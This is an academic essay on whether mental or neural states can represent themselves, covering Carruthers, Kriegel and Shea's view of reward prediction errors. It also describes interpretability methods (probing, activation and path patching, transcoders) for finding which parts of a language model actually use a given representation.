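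The forecast example shows that an unexercised disposition can help determine content. It is less helpful with self-representation, because the conclusion that it will be wet is still about the weather, whereas "I am experiencing red" is about the perceiver rather than the tomato. Elsewhere Carruthers describes a possible mechanism that would dispose anyone who thinks that P to think "I am thinking that P". If every immediate inference contributed to content, then for someone with this mechanism, the thought that it is raining would also mean "I am thinking that it is raining". A defender could accept this, but self-representation would then require very little.

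Millikan's theory requires more, namely that a percept's consumer acquired its function by using percepts of that kind. If it did, a particular percept can have a content that nothing uses. This matters for neural networks because they can respond to their states in many ways that played no part in reducing their errors during training.

### The percept and the thought about it

Carruthers explicitly says that conscious experiences are "targeted on themselves". But the same architecture allows a more modest description, in which the percept represents only red and the mind-reading system produces a separate thought that represents the percept. The same-state test is meant to detect this problem.

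Carruthers rejects the modest description because people can recognise a type of experience as "this again" and wonder whether others have it when they look at tomatoes. He thinks such recognition must rest on awareness of the experience, as recognising green rests on seeing green. A percept that represented only the colour would not provide that awareness. But Carruthers also says that whenever a percept leads someone to judge "red", the judgement "seems red" is appropriate on the same grounds. If the grounds are the same, the percept could supply "red" and the mind-reading system could add "seems".

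The theory does better on the success test. Suppose a white wall looks red under a red lamp. The judgement that it is red is false, but the judgement that it seems red is true. The consumer that judges how things seem therefore succeeds whenever the percept is present, whatever the colour of the wall. No fact about the wall could explain that consumer's success, whereas the later layers of the cat network succeed only when there is a cat.

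But a consumer's success can depend on something that doesn't represent itself. An inspector who records thermometer readings succeeds only if the records match the thermometers. Yet it would be strange to say that each thermometer represents its own reading, since the inspector has the thermometer itself and needs nothing to stand in for it. Millikan could reply that selection or learning may have shaped percepts and mind-reading to cooperate, while nothing shaped thermometers and inspectors to do so. Carruthers can't give this reply, because his preferred semantics doesn't require a history of selection or learning.

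### Content that cannot be wrong

Carruthers says that a percept's two contents could not "get out of line" with each other, because the second is always a seeming of whatever the first is. This gives him an advantage over inner sense theory, but it also means that the second content is never false. Even a percept that wrongly represents a wall as red correctly represents that the wall seems red. So the percept does not represent its own seeming by Harding's criterion.

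"I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, but it still has a meaning because its words have the same meanings as in sentences that can be false, such as "I am in Paris now". The percept's second content has no comparable use elsewhere. Also, a match that holds on every occasion cannot explain why a consumer succeeded on some occasions and failed on others.

Carruthers could allow for error by giving the percept a richer content. If "experience of red" meant that the state came from the eyes, a vivid mental image might have that content even though it didn't come from the eyes. But then the two contents could fail to match, and he would lose part of his case against an inner sense.

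### Objections and a change of view

Alex Byrne objected that a second mind-reading system might monitor the percepts that guide our movements. Those percepts would have both contents, but we could not report them or use them in planning. If they wouldn't be conscious, then something other than dual content must explain consciousness. Carruthers replies that such a system is very unlikely, since as far as we know higher-order thought has evolved only once. But he accepts that if it existed, the percepts would be phenomenally conscious. This is reasonable for the narrower question of self-representation, because a consumer doesn't have to be connected to speech to give a state its content.

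A related objection uses a hypothetical case in which the visual system relies on information about intended eye movements to work out what is moving in the scene. Carruthers denies that this would make its states higher-order, because carrying information about an intention is not enough. Some consumer must use the state in a thought about experience, and must understand that experience can be misleading. He accepts that "seems red" could in principle acquire the further content "seems to seem red", and so on, but says people lack the concepts that would produce these higher levels.

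In 2006 David Jehle and Uriah Kriegel argued that Carruthers's main argument against first-order theories works equally well against his own, and that any escape would commit him to other implausible claims. First-order theories explain consciousness by what a percept represents about the world or body and how the mind uses it. Carruthers had objected that these theories don't explain why availability to thought makes a percept conscious when availability to movement does not. His answer to Byrne suggests he would have responded that a dual content explains why the experience itself appears to the subject, whereas a functional role alone does not. That response works only if availability produces the second content.

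Carruthers later adopted a first-order theory, most fully in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019). On this view, a percept is conscious when the brain broadcasts its fine-grained content to many systems at once, and no second content is necessary. This removes his original motive for saying that percepts represent themselves, but it doesn't show that a consumer could never make a state represent itself.

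### Kriegel's integrated parts

Kriegel's self-representationalism offers a different way for one state to represent the world and itself. Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, sets out the version that Kriegel found most plausible in 2006. In this version, a conscious state M is a complex of two parts, one of which represents the other. Unlike a collection, a complex exists only while the right relation binds its parts together. A molecule, for example, stops existing if its atoms separate, even though every atom survives.

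The self-directed part cannot represent a state that isn't there, since M would not exist without both parts. But it can still misrepresent the other part. For example, it might represent an experience as one of blue when the other part represents green. Josh Weisberg argues that the self-directed part alone would then determine what the experience was like. To solve this, Kidd treats the self-directed part like the word "this", which picks out its object directly from the context. Because of how the parts fit together, it would never in fact misrepresent the other part, though error would remain logically possible.

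Kriegel's account, unlike Carruthers's, explains how a self-directed content could be wrong, because it divides the state into two parts that can conflict. One part represents the other, but it is not obvious why that makes the whole state represent itself. Carruthers's theory has only one state, so it is clear what would be representing what, but nothing in that state can conflict with anything else. Consumers also matter less in Kriegel's account, where the relation inside the state matters most.

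A researcher applying Kriegel's theory to a neural network would examine whether two signals depend on each other for some joint role, while one applying Carruthers's theory would examine what later parts of the network are disposed to do with a single signal.

### Availability in a language model

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried to measure something close to availability. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that a model is disposed to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ they calculated

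J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t would affect h_final,t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts, then multiplied the result by the matrix that produces the model's output scores. This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Activity along the direction for "lightning" tends to make the model more likely to output "lightning" at some point, even if it doesn't do so in the present context. The J-space consists of the activity that a few of these directions can capture together.

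Only a small part of the information about a concept is available in this sense. Gurnee and colleagues split vectors that stand for concepts into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6 or 7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. A probe might therefore easily decode a concept from activity that has almost no effect on what the model reports.

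Availability also differed from use. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the "Spanish" direction was active whether the task was to name the language, to name a famous author who wrote in it, to continue the passage or to notice a sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into it. Across eight passages, the swap changed the first two kinds of answer almost every time and left the other two largely alone. (It covered only the tokens of the question, so the unaffected tasks may have relied on information about the language at other positions.)

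On Carruthers's theory, the "Spanish" state would have the same content in all four tasks, because the model was disposed to use it in each. That seems right for its content about the passage, but there is much less reason to think the state also means "I am representing Spanish". When the swap makes the model call a Spanish passage French, the answer is wrong, so the consumer's success depends on the passage and not on the state.

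Another experiment comes closer to Carruthers's second consumer. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. Adding the "lightning" direction while the model read the question made it name lightning at the right point in its answer, and this worked for most of the concepts they tried. Here the correct answer depends on the model's own activations. But the researchers measured the response at the point where the answer names a concept, which is a better test of whether the model can identify the thought than of whether it can tell that it has one. The model may get only "lightning" from the state and take the idea of a thought from the question. The experiment also doesn't show that training shaped this route from state to report because such reports were correct, as a teleosemantic theory would require.

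The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache separate availability from self-monitoring, a system's capacity to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) treat the J-space as good evidence of availability and preliminary evidence of self-monitoring. In one of their examples, "damn" becomes active in the J-space after the model is told to suppress a thought and fails. If that signal represents the failure, it is a new state about an earlier one, so it would not pass the same-state test.

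Carruthers's theory also needs a mind-reading system that can use everything in a common store, since that is how one consumer gives all the percepts there a second content. In another commentary in the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible but are not convinced that they form a unified stream. Different representations might affect later processing through largely separate mechanisms. If so, a consumer could use one of them as information about the model while the others had no such consumer.

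The distinction between "is" and "seems" suggests a more direct experiment. After researchers replace "Spanish" with "French", the correct answer to "What language is this passage in?" is still Spanish, but the correct answer to "What language are you representing it as?" is French. A model that answered "French" to both questions would show no sign of having two consumers with different jobs. The model keeps writing in Spanish, so it still has information about the passage and could in principle answer the two questions differently.

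## Reward prediction errors as signals about other representations

The consumer in Carruthers's theory has to form thoughts about experience, so it needs some concept of experience. The brain's system for learning from reward seems to contain a much simpler consumer of information about a representation. When an animal receives more or less reward than it expected, certain neurons signal the difference, and another process uses the signal to correct the expectation. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Shea argues that this signal is about another representation, even though it occurs in rodents and perhaps insects, which presumably have no concept of representation.

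### Learning from a surprise

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods for learning how much reward to expect. The learner stores an estimate V(s) of the reward that will follow each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and uses the error to revise the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α determines how far a single prediction error moves the estimate.

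Suppose a monkey expects 4 drops of juice from pressing a lever and receives 10. The trial ends there, so V(s′) is 0 and the error is 10 − 4 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6. If the monkey keeps receiving 10 drops, the next error is 5.4 and the next estimate is 5.14. After twenty presses the estimate is about 9.3.

The method is called "temporal-difference" learning because it can also compare estimates made at different times. Suppose a tone sounds before the lever appears, and the estimate for the tone is 2. If γ is 0.9 and the lever's estimate is now 4.6, the lever's appearance produces an error of 0.9 × 4.6 − 2 = 2.14, although the monkey hasn't had juice yet. In De Font Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, and the surprise raises the value of the sound, which afterwards predicts reward.

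Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal of this kind in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, which fire at a steady background rate when nothing surprising happens. Their monkeys had learned that a cue came about a second before some juice. When juice arrived without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When the cue came first, they fired at the cue and didn't respond to the juice. When the cue came but the juice did not, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. Neurons that simply signalled reward would have responded to the expected juice and ignored the cue. (Later studies suggest that individual dopamine neurons differ more than a single error signal would predict, although their responses are more alike when a reward arrives.)

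Shea's argument uses a simpler model, in which the estimates are for actions and the reward is immediate. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe it as a loop. A decision procedure chooses actions in proportion to their expected rewards, a comparison yields the difference (δ) between the expected and actual reward, and the system revises its estimate. The producer is the mechanism that makes the comparison, the signal is δ, and the consumer is the process that revises the stored estimate. The consumer performs its function when the estimates move closer to the actions' actual rewards, because the decision procedure then chooses better actions.

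### The argument for metarepresentation

Under Shea's sufficient condition, a state M is a metarepresentation if its correctness or satisfaction condition concerns the content of another representation. A correctness condition is what must be true for a state to be accurate, and a satisfaction condition is what must happen for an instruction to be carried out. Shea adds that M must concern one of the other state's representational properties. A blog post about Shea's paper illustrates this with a price tag. The remark that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is about a representation but not its content. "That's more than I was planning on spending" is about the price the tag represents, so it counts as a metarepresentation.

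Shea thinks the error signal meets this condition in two ways, because it has both descriptive and imperative content. The descriptive content is that the agent's estimate of an action's average reward differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. The imperative content is to revise the estimate up or down in proportion to that difference. In the example, δ is accurate if the reward exceeded the represented value of 4 by 6, and the instruction is satisfied if the estimate rises in proportion.

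On Shea's reading, an error signal of 6 represents that the estimate differs from the latest feedback by 6, which doesn't imply that the estimate is wrong by 6. If a lever gives 10 drops on some presses and 0 on others, an estimate of 4 may be exactly right as an average. A press that gives 10 still produces an error of 6, and the signal is accurate. The resulting revision makes the estimate slightly worse on that occasion, but with a small learning rate such errors largely cancel out over many presses.

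The signal can also be false. If noise reduces it from 6 to 3, the estimate rises only to 4.3. The error is in the signal, because the revising process responded correctly to a signal of 3. The signal and the estimate can mismatch because they are separate states, whereas a pattern's strength could never misrepresent itself in this way.

### Could the signal be only about reward?

A sceptic could accept this mechanism but give the signal a more modest content. On this deflationary reading, δ = 6 means that the lever has just delivered 6 more drops of juice than usual, which is a fact about the lever and the juice, not about any representation.

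Correlations alone won't settle whether a reward prediction error represents another representation. The error signal depends on both the reward and the estimate, so it raises the problem that Sebastián and Artiga pose for statistical theories of content in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*.

The argument for Shea's reading, which Pain and Mann also adopt, is that the metarepresentational content explains why revising the estimate works. The two readings differ when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the lever always yields a reward of 10 and the monkey still expects 4. The latest reward was normal, so on the deflationary reading the accurate signal would be 0, which would leave the estimate at 4. The monkey learns because the signal is 6, which is false on the deflationary reading and true on Shea's. A theory that ties content to a consumer's success should favor the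 reading on which the signal is accurate when it helps the consumer.

A more careful sceptic might replace "usually" with a summary of the monkey's own history, and say that δ represents how far the latest payoff exceeds a weighted average of past payoffs. The update rule makes the estimate just such an average, with recent payoffs counting for more, plus a shrinking remnant of the initial value. This proposal is harder to dismiss, because the history is a fact about the world and the signal would normally match it closely. But suppose some disturbance in the brain lowers the estimate from 10 to 4 while the payoff stays at 10. Judged against the history, the correct signal would be 0, but the consumer needs a signal of 6. Past payoffs help explain successful revision only because the estimate usually reflects them, so their role is mediated, in Shea's terms, unlike that of the estimate's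 content.

The brain presumably compares expected and actual rewards by having some neurons inhibit others. This circuit can work by subtracting one physical magnitude from another, but the comparison succeeds only if the magnitudes represent the two rewards on the same scale. If firing at 40 spikes per second represents an expected 4 drops of juice and 10 drops arrive, subtracting 40 from 10 would be useless, however precisely the brain did it. The signal therefore concerns the estimate's content and not just its physical magnitude.

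### The extension to predictive processing

Pain and Mann apply the argument to predictive processing, the theory that the brain is a hierarchy of models that constantly predict their own input. Each model sends predictions to the one below it and receives prediction errors back. It then adjusts to account for the error and passes on any error that remains. The lower model is the producer of the error signal, and the higher model is its consumer. The signal's content is the size of the difference between the higher model's prediction and the lower model's input.

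A predictive hierarchy differs from Shea's case in two ways. First, neuroscientists have found reward prediction errors in the brain, whereas Pain and Mann accept that it is still unsettled whether the brain contains a predictive hierarchy. Second, Shea's simple system stores only an expected reward for each action, and the error concerns that number. A predictive hierarchy contains models of how things cause one another, and one model can produce many predictions. Pain and Mann therefore hold that the error concerns the prediction, not the model that produced it. A wrong prediction about a lever doesn't by itself show which part of the model is wrong.

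Pain and Mann consider the objection that a metarepresentation cannot help to create the representation it is about. If a model represented the world only because error signals kept correcting it, those signals would have no representation to be about until they had corrected it. They reply that a model gets its content by resembling the causal structure of the world, perhaps starting from a rough innate structure, and that error signals only make it more accurate. This seems right, and it applies to the monkey too, since an estimate of 4 has content before any error corrects it.

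Their account is less clear about whether an error signal is also about the world. They describe someone who wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes for a sinister figure, and they say both the predictions and the errors have the content that a sinister figure is there. This is hard to reconcile with the view that an error signal's content is the size of a mismatch. A signal could have both contents, but they would need to explain what the consumer gains from each.

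*Predictive processing and the representation wars* (2017) rejects the whole approach. It argues that prediction and error signals concern only nearby conditions inside the system, so an account of how they work doesn't need the concept of representation. On this view, teleosemantics can't help, because it determines what a representation is about only after something else has shown that it is a representation. Pain and Mann would deny this, since they define representation by cooperation between a sender and a receiver. The objection still has some force against simple error signals, which resemble the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Arithmetic can describe every step of the monkey's update, but it doesn't explain why the revised estimates lead to more juice. Explaining that requires at least that the estimates represent reward.

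### Why the signal does not represent itself

If Shea is right, a consumer can use information about a representation without having any concept of representation. The revising process responds to δ, and its success depends on how well δ matches the content of the estimate. But δ is a very simple higher-order state, separate from the estimate, so it fails the same-state test.

The estimate doesn't represent itself either. It is meant to match the lever's payoff. The revising process does read the estimate directly, because it needs the 4 in order to add 0.6 to it, but this process is in the same position as the inspector with the thermometers.

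For δ to pass, some consumer would have to use a property of δ as information about δ. Suppose the pathway that carries the signal sometimes misfires and adds a large random amount, and the revising process learns to ignore errors above 20. It succeeds when those large signals are misfires. A signal of 25 might then represent its own unreliability, and would do so falsely if the lever had actually paid a jackpot. But rare jackpots are a poor guide to what a lever usually pays, so ignoring them could help even if the pathway never misfired. An experimenter would have to vary misfires and jackpots separately to find out which explains the consumer's success.

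The estimate could also come with a measure of its own uncertainty. In the Kalman filter, a standard statistical method, the learning rate is v/(v + n), where v is the variance of the estimate and n is the variance of individual payoffs around their average. If v is 1 and n is 9, the learning rate is 0.1 and the estimate rises from 4 to 4.6, as before. If v is 9, the learning rate is 0.5 and the same prediction error raises the estimate to 7. The revising process needs both the estimate and its variance, which is a reason to count them as a single complex state. But the deflationary reading is now much more plausible, because a low variance could simply mean that the lever's average payoff is probably close to 4, which is a claim about juice rather than about the estimate.

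Pain and Mann discuss an experiment in which Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. A correct choice earned a full reward and a wrong one earned nothing, but the monkeys could also choose a safe target that always gave about 80% of the full reward. They chose it more often when the motion was harder to judge. A representation of how likely each target was to give a reward would explain these choices, so they don't show that the monkeys represented their own uncertainty.

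### When the consumer works only during training

Artificial actor-critic networks use the same kind of error. The critic estimates future reward, the actor chooses what to do, and δ usually changes the weights of both. The process that changes the weights is part of the training program, not a layer of the network. It can still have a function, since Pain and Mann count explicit design among the processes that can give a device a function. So Shea's analysis can apply to the network and its training program taken together.

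Only the critic's update clearly supports the metarepresentational content, though. Suppose an actor presses two levers equally often, and they give rewards of 10 and 6. If the critic expects 4, the errors are 6 and 2. If it expects 8, they are 2 and −2. Either way, the first lever's error is 4 higher, and under a standard update rule the actor's average shift toward that lever is the same. A bad estimate can make the actor's learning more erratic, but its average direction depends on the rewards. The critic's update, by contrast, needs an error that correctly measures the difference between the reward and the critic's own estimate.

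Engineers usually fix the weights after training. The actor can then choose actions without calculating the prediction error δ, and nothing revises the critic's estimates. The deployed network therefore has no consumer for the error signal, and often does not compute the signal. An animal's brain keeps learning as it acts, so its error signals still have a consumer.

A language model with fixed weights might still learn from rewards described in its prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) investigates this with three tasks: a two-step decision task, movement around a grid, and prediction of the next item in a graph. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that are mostly inactive at any one time, and correlated those features with the prediction errors (δ) of ordinary reinforcement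 learning agents. In a model with fixed weights, a consumer of the error would have to be a later component of the network. Because the causal mask prevents that component from overwriting an estimate at an earlier position, it would have to write a revised estimate as a new state. A correlation with δ addresses only the information test. To identify the consumer, researchers would need to change the error signal and check whether the later estimate moves in the right direction and by the right amount.

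## How consumers are located in a trained network

Finding information in a network is much easier than finding a consumer of it. Researchers usually begin by adding a probe that decodes the information, but the network itself may contain nothing that uses it. To find out, they have to change the state that carries the information and see how the rest of the network responds. The components that respond are the state's readers. A reader is a consumer only if its success also depends on what the state corresponds to, which is harder to establish.

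### What a probe leaves open

A probe can score well because it is good at learning, whatever the network has done. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by training probes on random labels as well as real ones. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its accuracy could come from its own capacity to learn.

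A probe's high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt those predictions.

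Self-information is an extreme case. The strength of a pattern along a direction is a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe can recover it perfectly in any network, even an untrained one. The probe would also be highly selective, because it could not learn random labels from a single number.

Recent studies have measured how much the information a probe can decode differs from the information a network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a probe that decodes truth from the model, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top hundred features on each list had only twelve in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.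 Removing features that were on both lists changed the model's answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the answer on about 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports an attention head in Mistral-7B that arranges demographic groups much as their real survey answers do. A probe on this head came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did, though it was poor at ordering the groups on individual questions. Yet the model made very little use of this information, since replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their error.

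A probe can also fail to decode information from a state that later layers use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. Probes could recover little information about the count from an object's activations in the middle layers, yet replacing those activations changed the model's count. In the last layer, probes decoded the count well, but replacing the activations did not change it. The middle-layer states may carry some intermediate signal that later layers turn into a count. So a state can have a consumer even when a probe fails on it, and changing the output by intervening on a state does not show what information the state carries.

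### A state with two readers

Suppose that a network's state is h = (3, 0.9), where 3 is a feature of the photograph and 0.9 is the state's own strength. Two later components each multiply the state by their weights and add up the results:

reader 1, weights (1, 0): 1 × 3 + 0 × 0.9 = 3

reader 2, weights (0, 2): 0 × 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

A probe with weights (0, 1) decodes the strength exactly, and would do so even if neither reader existed. Lowering the strength to 0.2 while keeping the 3 fixed leaves reader 1's output at 3 but reduces reader 2's output from 1.8 to 0.4, which shows that only reader 2 reads the state's strength.

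This toy state makes the experiment easy because it stores strength as a separate number. In the cat network, lowering the strength would also weaken the evidence for a cat. The toy example also doesn't specify how the network uses reader 2's output. If the network uses that output to discount blurred photographs, reader 2 succeeds when strength matches the quality of the photograph, and the state need not represent its own strength.

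### From possible readers to actual ones

In a real network, the search for consumers starts with the components that can read the state, given the causal mask and the order of the layers. This leaves many candidates. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, counts about 630 million possible pairs of writers and readers in GPT-2 small, a model with only twelve layers.

The next step is to inspect the weights. Wang scores each pair with a coupling coefficient,

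C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream, and R is the matrix through which another reads from it. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C runs from 0 to 1, and for randomly oriented components the average of C² is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, so a chance value of C is about 0.04. If a component wrote only the toy state's strength, its C would be 0 with reader 1 and 1 with reader 2. An attention head can read a state through its queries, keys and values, so it needs a separate score for each.

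Wang found that 70–89% of pairs of heads were either much more or much less aligned than expected by chance. Alignment is therefore too common to identify a consumer on its own. Wang also notes that the weights show which channels are possible but not how much the network uses them. *Talking Heads* (2024) used the weights to locate narrow channels between particular heads, then intervened on those channels. Scaling a single component of an earlier head's output was enough to make a later head attend to a different name.

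Activation patching is the standard intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run it on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting one activation with the saved value, and see whether the answer moves toward "Paris". In the notation of *Information Flow Routes* (2024), slightly simplified, the effect of patching a state h is

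f(x) − f(x | do(h(x) = h(x′)))

Here x is the original input, x′ is the other input, f is whatever the researchers measure, and "do" means they set the state by hand. To find readers, they should measure each candidate's own output as well as the model's final answer. In the toy network, f is reader 2's output and the effect is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4.

Ablation replaces the state with zeros or with its average value. Patching is usually more precise, because the two prompts can differ in only one respect. But the choice of the second prompt matters a good deal, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends trying several kinds.

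The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose a network needs both of two components to give the right answer. Disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a disrupted run doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat disrupting and restoring as separate experiments, the first testing whether a component is necessary and the second whether it is sufficient.

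*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) locates a reader by copying attention outputs in both directions between a normal run and an altered one. Earlier text shifts the model's preference from the number 7 toward 5. For the altered run, the researchers replaced the values that attention reads from that text in layers 32 and 33 but left the keys unchanged. Copying the resulting attention outputs into a normal run moved the preference partly back toward 7. The researchers also restored the normal outputs in the altered run. Layer 33 contributed more than layer 32, but it may not have been the first reader, since the attention outputs already differed at layer 30.

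### Isolating one route

Patching a state can change the output of a component that does not read that state directly. Suppose reader 2 reads the state, and reader 3 multiplies reader 2's output by 0.5. When a patch lowers the state's strength to 0.2, reader 3's output falls from 0.9 to 0.2. An ordinary patch therefore makes reader 3 look like a reader of the state, although it reads only reader 2's output.

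Path patching separates the two possibilities. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their output to the stream:

G(x) = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x occurs four times, once for each route to the output, so they give each occurrence its own copy:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

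Changing only x₃ changes what f₁ receives from f₀ without changing f₀'s direct contribution to the output. In a large model, researchers get a similar result by freezing components at their normal values. If they freeze reader 2's output at 1.8 and lower the state's strength, reader 3's output does not change.

Path patching is the most useful technique for the same-state test if researchers freeze enough of the other components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the method, froze the other attention heads but let the MLPs recompute. An MLP on the path could therefore turn the original state into a new one, and the receiving head might respond only to the new state.

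Attention blocking stops an attention head from passing information directly between two positions. Researchers set the score between positions t and s to −∞ before the head turns its scores into weights. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the weight a(t,s) becomes 0, and the head's other weights grow so that they sum to one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) warns that information may already have passed between the positions in an earlier layer.

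Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used this technique on small models that complete nested brackets such as ([{}]). Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random block. Probes could decode how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream had almost no effect.

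Depth and similar information do appear to have a consumer. When Sharma and colleagues took directions their probes had found and removed them from the head's queries and keys, attention to the right bracket collapsed. An ablation can rule out only consumers that come after it. Removing directions from the last block's output, where the probes were applied, probably did not reveal this consumer because the head had already run.

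For the matrix that produces the output scores, researchers can calculate the effect without an intervention. The stream is a sum of contributions, so the score of token t is

L_t = x_n · o_t = x_0 · o_t + c_1 · o_t + … + c_n · o_t

where o_t is the column of the output matrix for that token. Direct logit attribution credits each contribution c_i with its own term, c_i · o_t. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this decomposition for a very small model. Larger models usually rescale the stream first, so researchers hold the scale fixed. A state that affects the answer only through other components gets no credit.

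### Tracing features

MLPs are difficult to trace because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. Researchers train it to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, using a large set of features of which few are active at once. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the effect of a source feature s on a later feature t as

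A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t), with w(s→t) = e_t · J d_s

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s is the direction it writes, e_t is the direction the later feature reads, and J describes how the layers between the two transmit a small change. If the toy state's strength were a feature, its activation would be 0.9, its weight to reader 2 would be 2, and the attribution would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

The calculation is this simple because researchers freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling. They would therefore miss a consumer head that used a state's strength to decide where to attend, because the frozen pattern cannot change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for this case that isolates the earlier signals that make a head attend from one token to another.

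### Does the reader follow the state or the input?

Suppose blurred photographs lower the state's strength, and another part of the stream also records blur. A component that read only the blur could output 1.8 whenever reader 2 did. Their outputs would differ only if researchers changed either the strength or the photograph while holding the other fixed.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that this problem is common. They trained language models to report how active one of their own neurons was, and the reports were accurate on new text. But when they replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, reports on neurons in late layers followed the new values no better than chance, except at the last token positions. The models had apparently learned to estimate the activation from other signals correlated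 with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

Their remedy was to replace the values during training as well, and to reward the model for reporting the replacement. The training loss was

L = w L_natural + (1 − w) L_replaced + β L_drift

L_natural and L_replaced measure errors in reporting natural and replaced values, and L_drift penalises changes in the model's ordinary predictions. Training with these losses removed most of the bypass and made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Researchers need to test reports of both natural and replaced values, because a model that reports only replaced values correctly may just be detecting that something is abnormal.

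### How the search can mislead

Some networks have backup components that become active when a main component fails, so removing a real consumer may hardly change the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe three heads in GPT-2 small that help it choose the right name in a sentence. Removing all three changed the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. To find backups, they compare a component's effect with and without the main set S:

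growth(u) = E(u | S removed) − E(u | S present)

E measures how much the output changes when researchers remove u. Removing a backup has a small effect at first and a large one after S is removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this score reached 0.94 at identifying the known backups, while the best score from the intact model reached 0.67. Using this score requires researchers to already know the main components. Measuring each reader's own output also helps. If a backup compensates for 1 of the 1.4 that reader 2 loses, the final answer changes by only 0.4, but reader 2's output still falls by 1.4.

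Patches can also create effects that the network never produces on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no effect on the output, the second is always 0 but has an output weight of 2, and the third copies the input with an output weight of 1. Inputs of 1 and 3 give hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), and outputs of 1 and 3. Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch appears to have found where the network stores the input, but it changed the output by activating a unit that is otherwise always 0. Patching only the part of the direction that affects the output, (0, 1, 0), leaves the output at 1, which reveals the error.

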